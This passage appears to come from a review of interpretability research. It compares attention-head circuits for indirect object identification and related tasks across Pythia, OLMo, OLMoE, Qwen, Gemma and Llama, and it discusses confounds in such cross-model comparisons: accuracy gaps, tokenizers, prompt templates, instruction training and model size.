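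The evidence for such a sharp division is mixed. The gap between the strongest head and the next is larger in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B, so only Gemma clearly lacks a dominant head. The Qwen circuits also vary, since the strongest connection between two heads had an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. A signal can be present without showing up in the two directions of greatest variation. In Qwen3-1.7B, a head in layer 15 already affects the answer and passes information to both main heads in layer 17.

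### IOI in three models with different architectures

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on IOI and three other tasks. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large block, and sends each token through only eight of them, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

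Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their output with its average, and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the results for IOI in percentage points. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.

| Model | Accuracy before removal (%) | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4 | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
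| OLMo 1B | 87.8 | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6 | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

The kind of head that mattered most varied between models. Random heads from the same layers did much less damage than the S-inhibition heads in Pythia and OLMo, or than the name movers in OLMoE. Among the twelve combinations of four tasks and three models, no two had both the same most important kind of head and a similar effect. Previous-token heads mattered most in OLMoE on every task except IOI. Xu suggests that this may be typical of mixture-of-experts models, but the study included only one, so this is a hypothesis to test on others.

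Measuring accuracy exaggerates the contrast. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so by that measure these heads matter in OLMoE too. Before any removal, OLMoE ranked some word other than the two names first on about 41 per cent of prompts. The gain of 26 points may therefore mean that it ranked other words first less often, not that it chose better between the names.

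Xu's results for Pythia 1B also appear to contradict those of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers were important throughout the Pythia family, but the two studies selected heads differently. Tigges and colleagues kept a head only if it passed a test for the role and corrupting it lowered the logit difference. Xu selected heads by their attention alone, so the group may include heads that attend to the right name without helping to produce it. Xu also found that removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together made the model score the wrong name higher on average, which suggests that the name movers matter when the S-inhibition heads are missing.

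Another of Xu's results is a reason for caution. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57 per cent of Xu's prompts, but did so on nearly all of the prompts used by Wang and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues. The prompts are nearly the same, so some detail of Xu's set-up probably has a large effect.

Two further studies offer weaker evidence about architecture. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that circuits for IOI, induction and factual recall are more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, and attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. But the two families also differ in training data. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52 to 82 per cent similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. These percentages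 depend on the rule for matching components across models, and the paper warns against calling the circuits universal.

### Other reasons why two models might differ

Unequal accuracy is the most obvious problem when comparing results between models. In Kisako and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B answered every agreement item correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B answered only 43 per cent correctly. On sums in digits, Qwen3-4B scored 92 per cent and Gemma-2 2B scored 67 per cent. A circuit found in the weaker model partly explains its errors. Unequal accuracy does not always spoil the comparison, though, and Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B still had very similar transfer patterns. The simplest precaution is to compare models only on items they all answer correctly.

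Tokenizers can change both the task, as they do for addition, and the examples. Kisako and colleagues filtered their examples separately for each model family to keep the clean and counterfactual prompts equally long, so the families were not all tested on the same items. Xu used only words that are single tokens in all three models, which is a stronger control but limits the vocabulary.

Prompt format can affect which circuit is found, even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 32 variants of four tasks, which differ in features such as the number of people in an IOI sentence or whether it is active or passive. A circuit for one variant often failed on another. In all three models tested, there were pairs of IOI variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other. If one researcher studies Llama with one template and another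 studies Gemma with a different one, the template alone could make the models look different. Using the same set of templates in every model would help show whether a difference comes from the model or the template.

Averaging over models can produce a pattern that no model has. In the invented example, the averaged scores put the agreement circuit at the same distance, 1.01, from pronouns and from addition, even though model A groups agreement with pronouns and model B groups it with addition. Averages such as Hanna and colleagues' circuit sizes for five models are best read alongside each model's results.

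Further training is another confound. In Bhardia and colleagues' study, both models that differed from Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen models were apparently base models. The difference could therefore come from the training instead of the family. Comparing the base and instruction-trained versions of one model would help separate the two, and Li and Subramani included both versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Using RelP, they found specificity for heads and MLP blocks in both Gemma models and neither Llama model, so on that measure family mattered more than instruction training. Nepal and colleagues likewise found that the same layers remained critical for mathematics after further training.

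Researchers can also use a network called a crosscoder to learn one set of features from both versions at once. This lets them match features between the versions, which they can't readily do with separately learned sets. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, applied a crosscoder to Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Features specific to one version reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder, but ablating them harmed performance on the task no more specifically than a matched random control did. A reproducible difference between two models may therefore have little to do with how they perform the task.

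### How large are the models?

The direct comparisons cover small models. Tigges and colleagues tested behaviour in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only in those of up to 2.8 billion because of the computation required. Xu's largest model has 7 billion parameters and Bhardia and colleagues' has 9 billion. Developers generally do not publish the sizes of the leading commercial systems, but some openly available models have around a trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the 9-billion-parameter model.

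Some larger models have been studied individually. Han and colleagues' experiments on four domains included a model with 123 billion parameters, the largest stated size among the studies described here. Lieberum and colleagues studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and Xu cites their work as evidence that Chinchilla uses different heads from smaller models for the same task. Researchers at Anthropic have studied features in Claude 3 Sonnet and how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes individual prompts, but neither model's size is public.

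Size matters partly because it limits the choice of tasks. To include the smallest models, Tigges and colleagues had to use tasks so simple that most of the models performed them equally well. They expect that models may solve harder tasks, which small models cannot do, in more varied ways. If so, the similarity found on IOI and subject–verb agreement would overstate how alike large models are on commonsense or multi-step mathematics.
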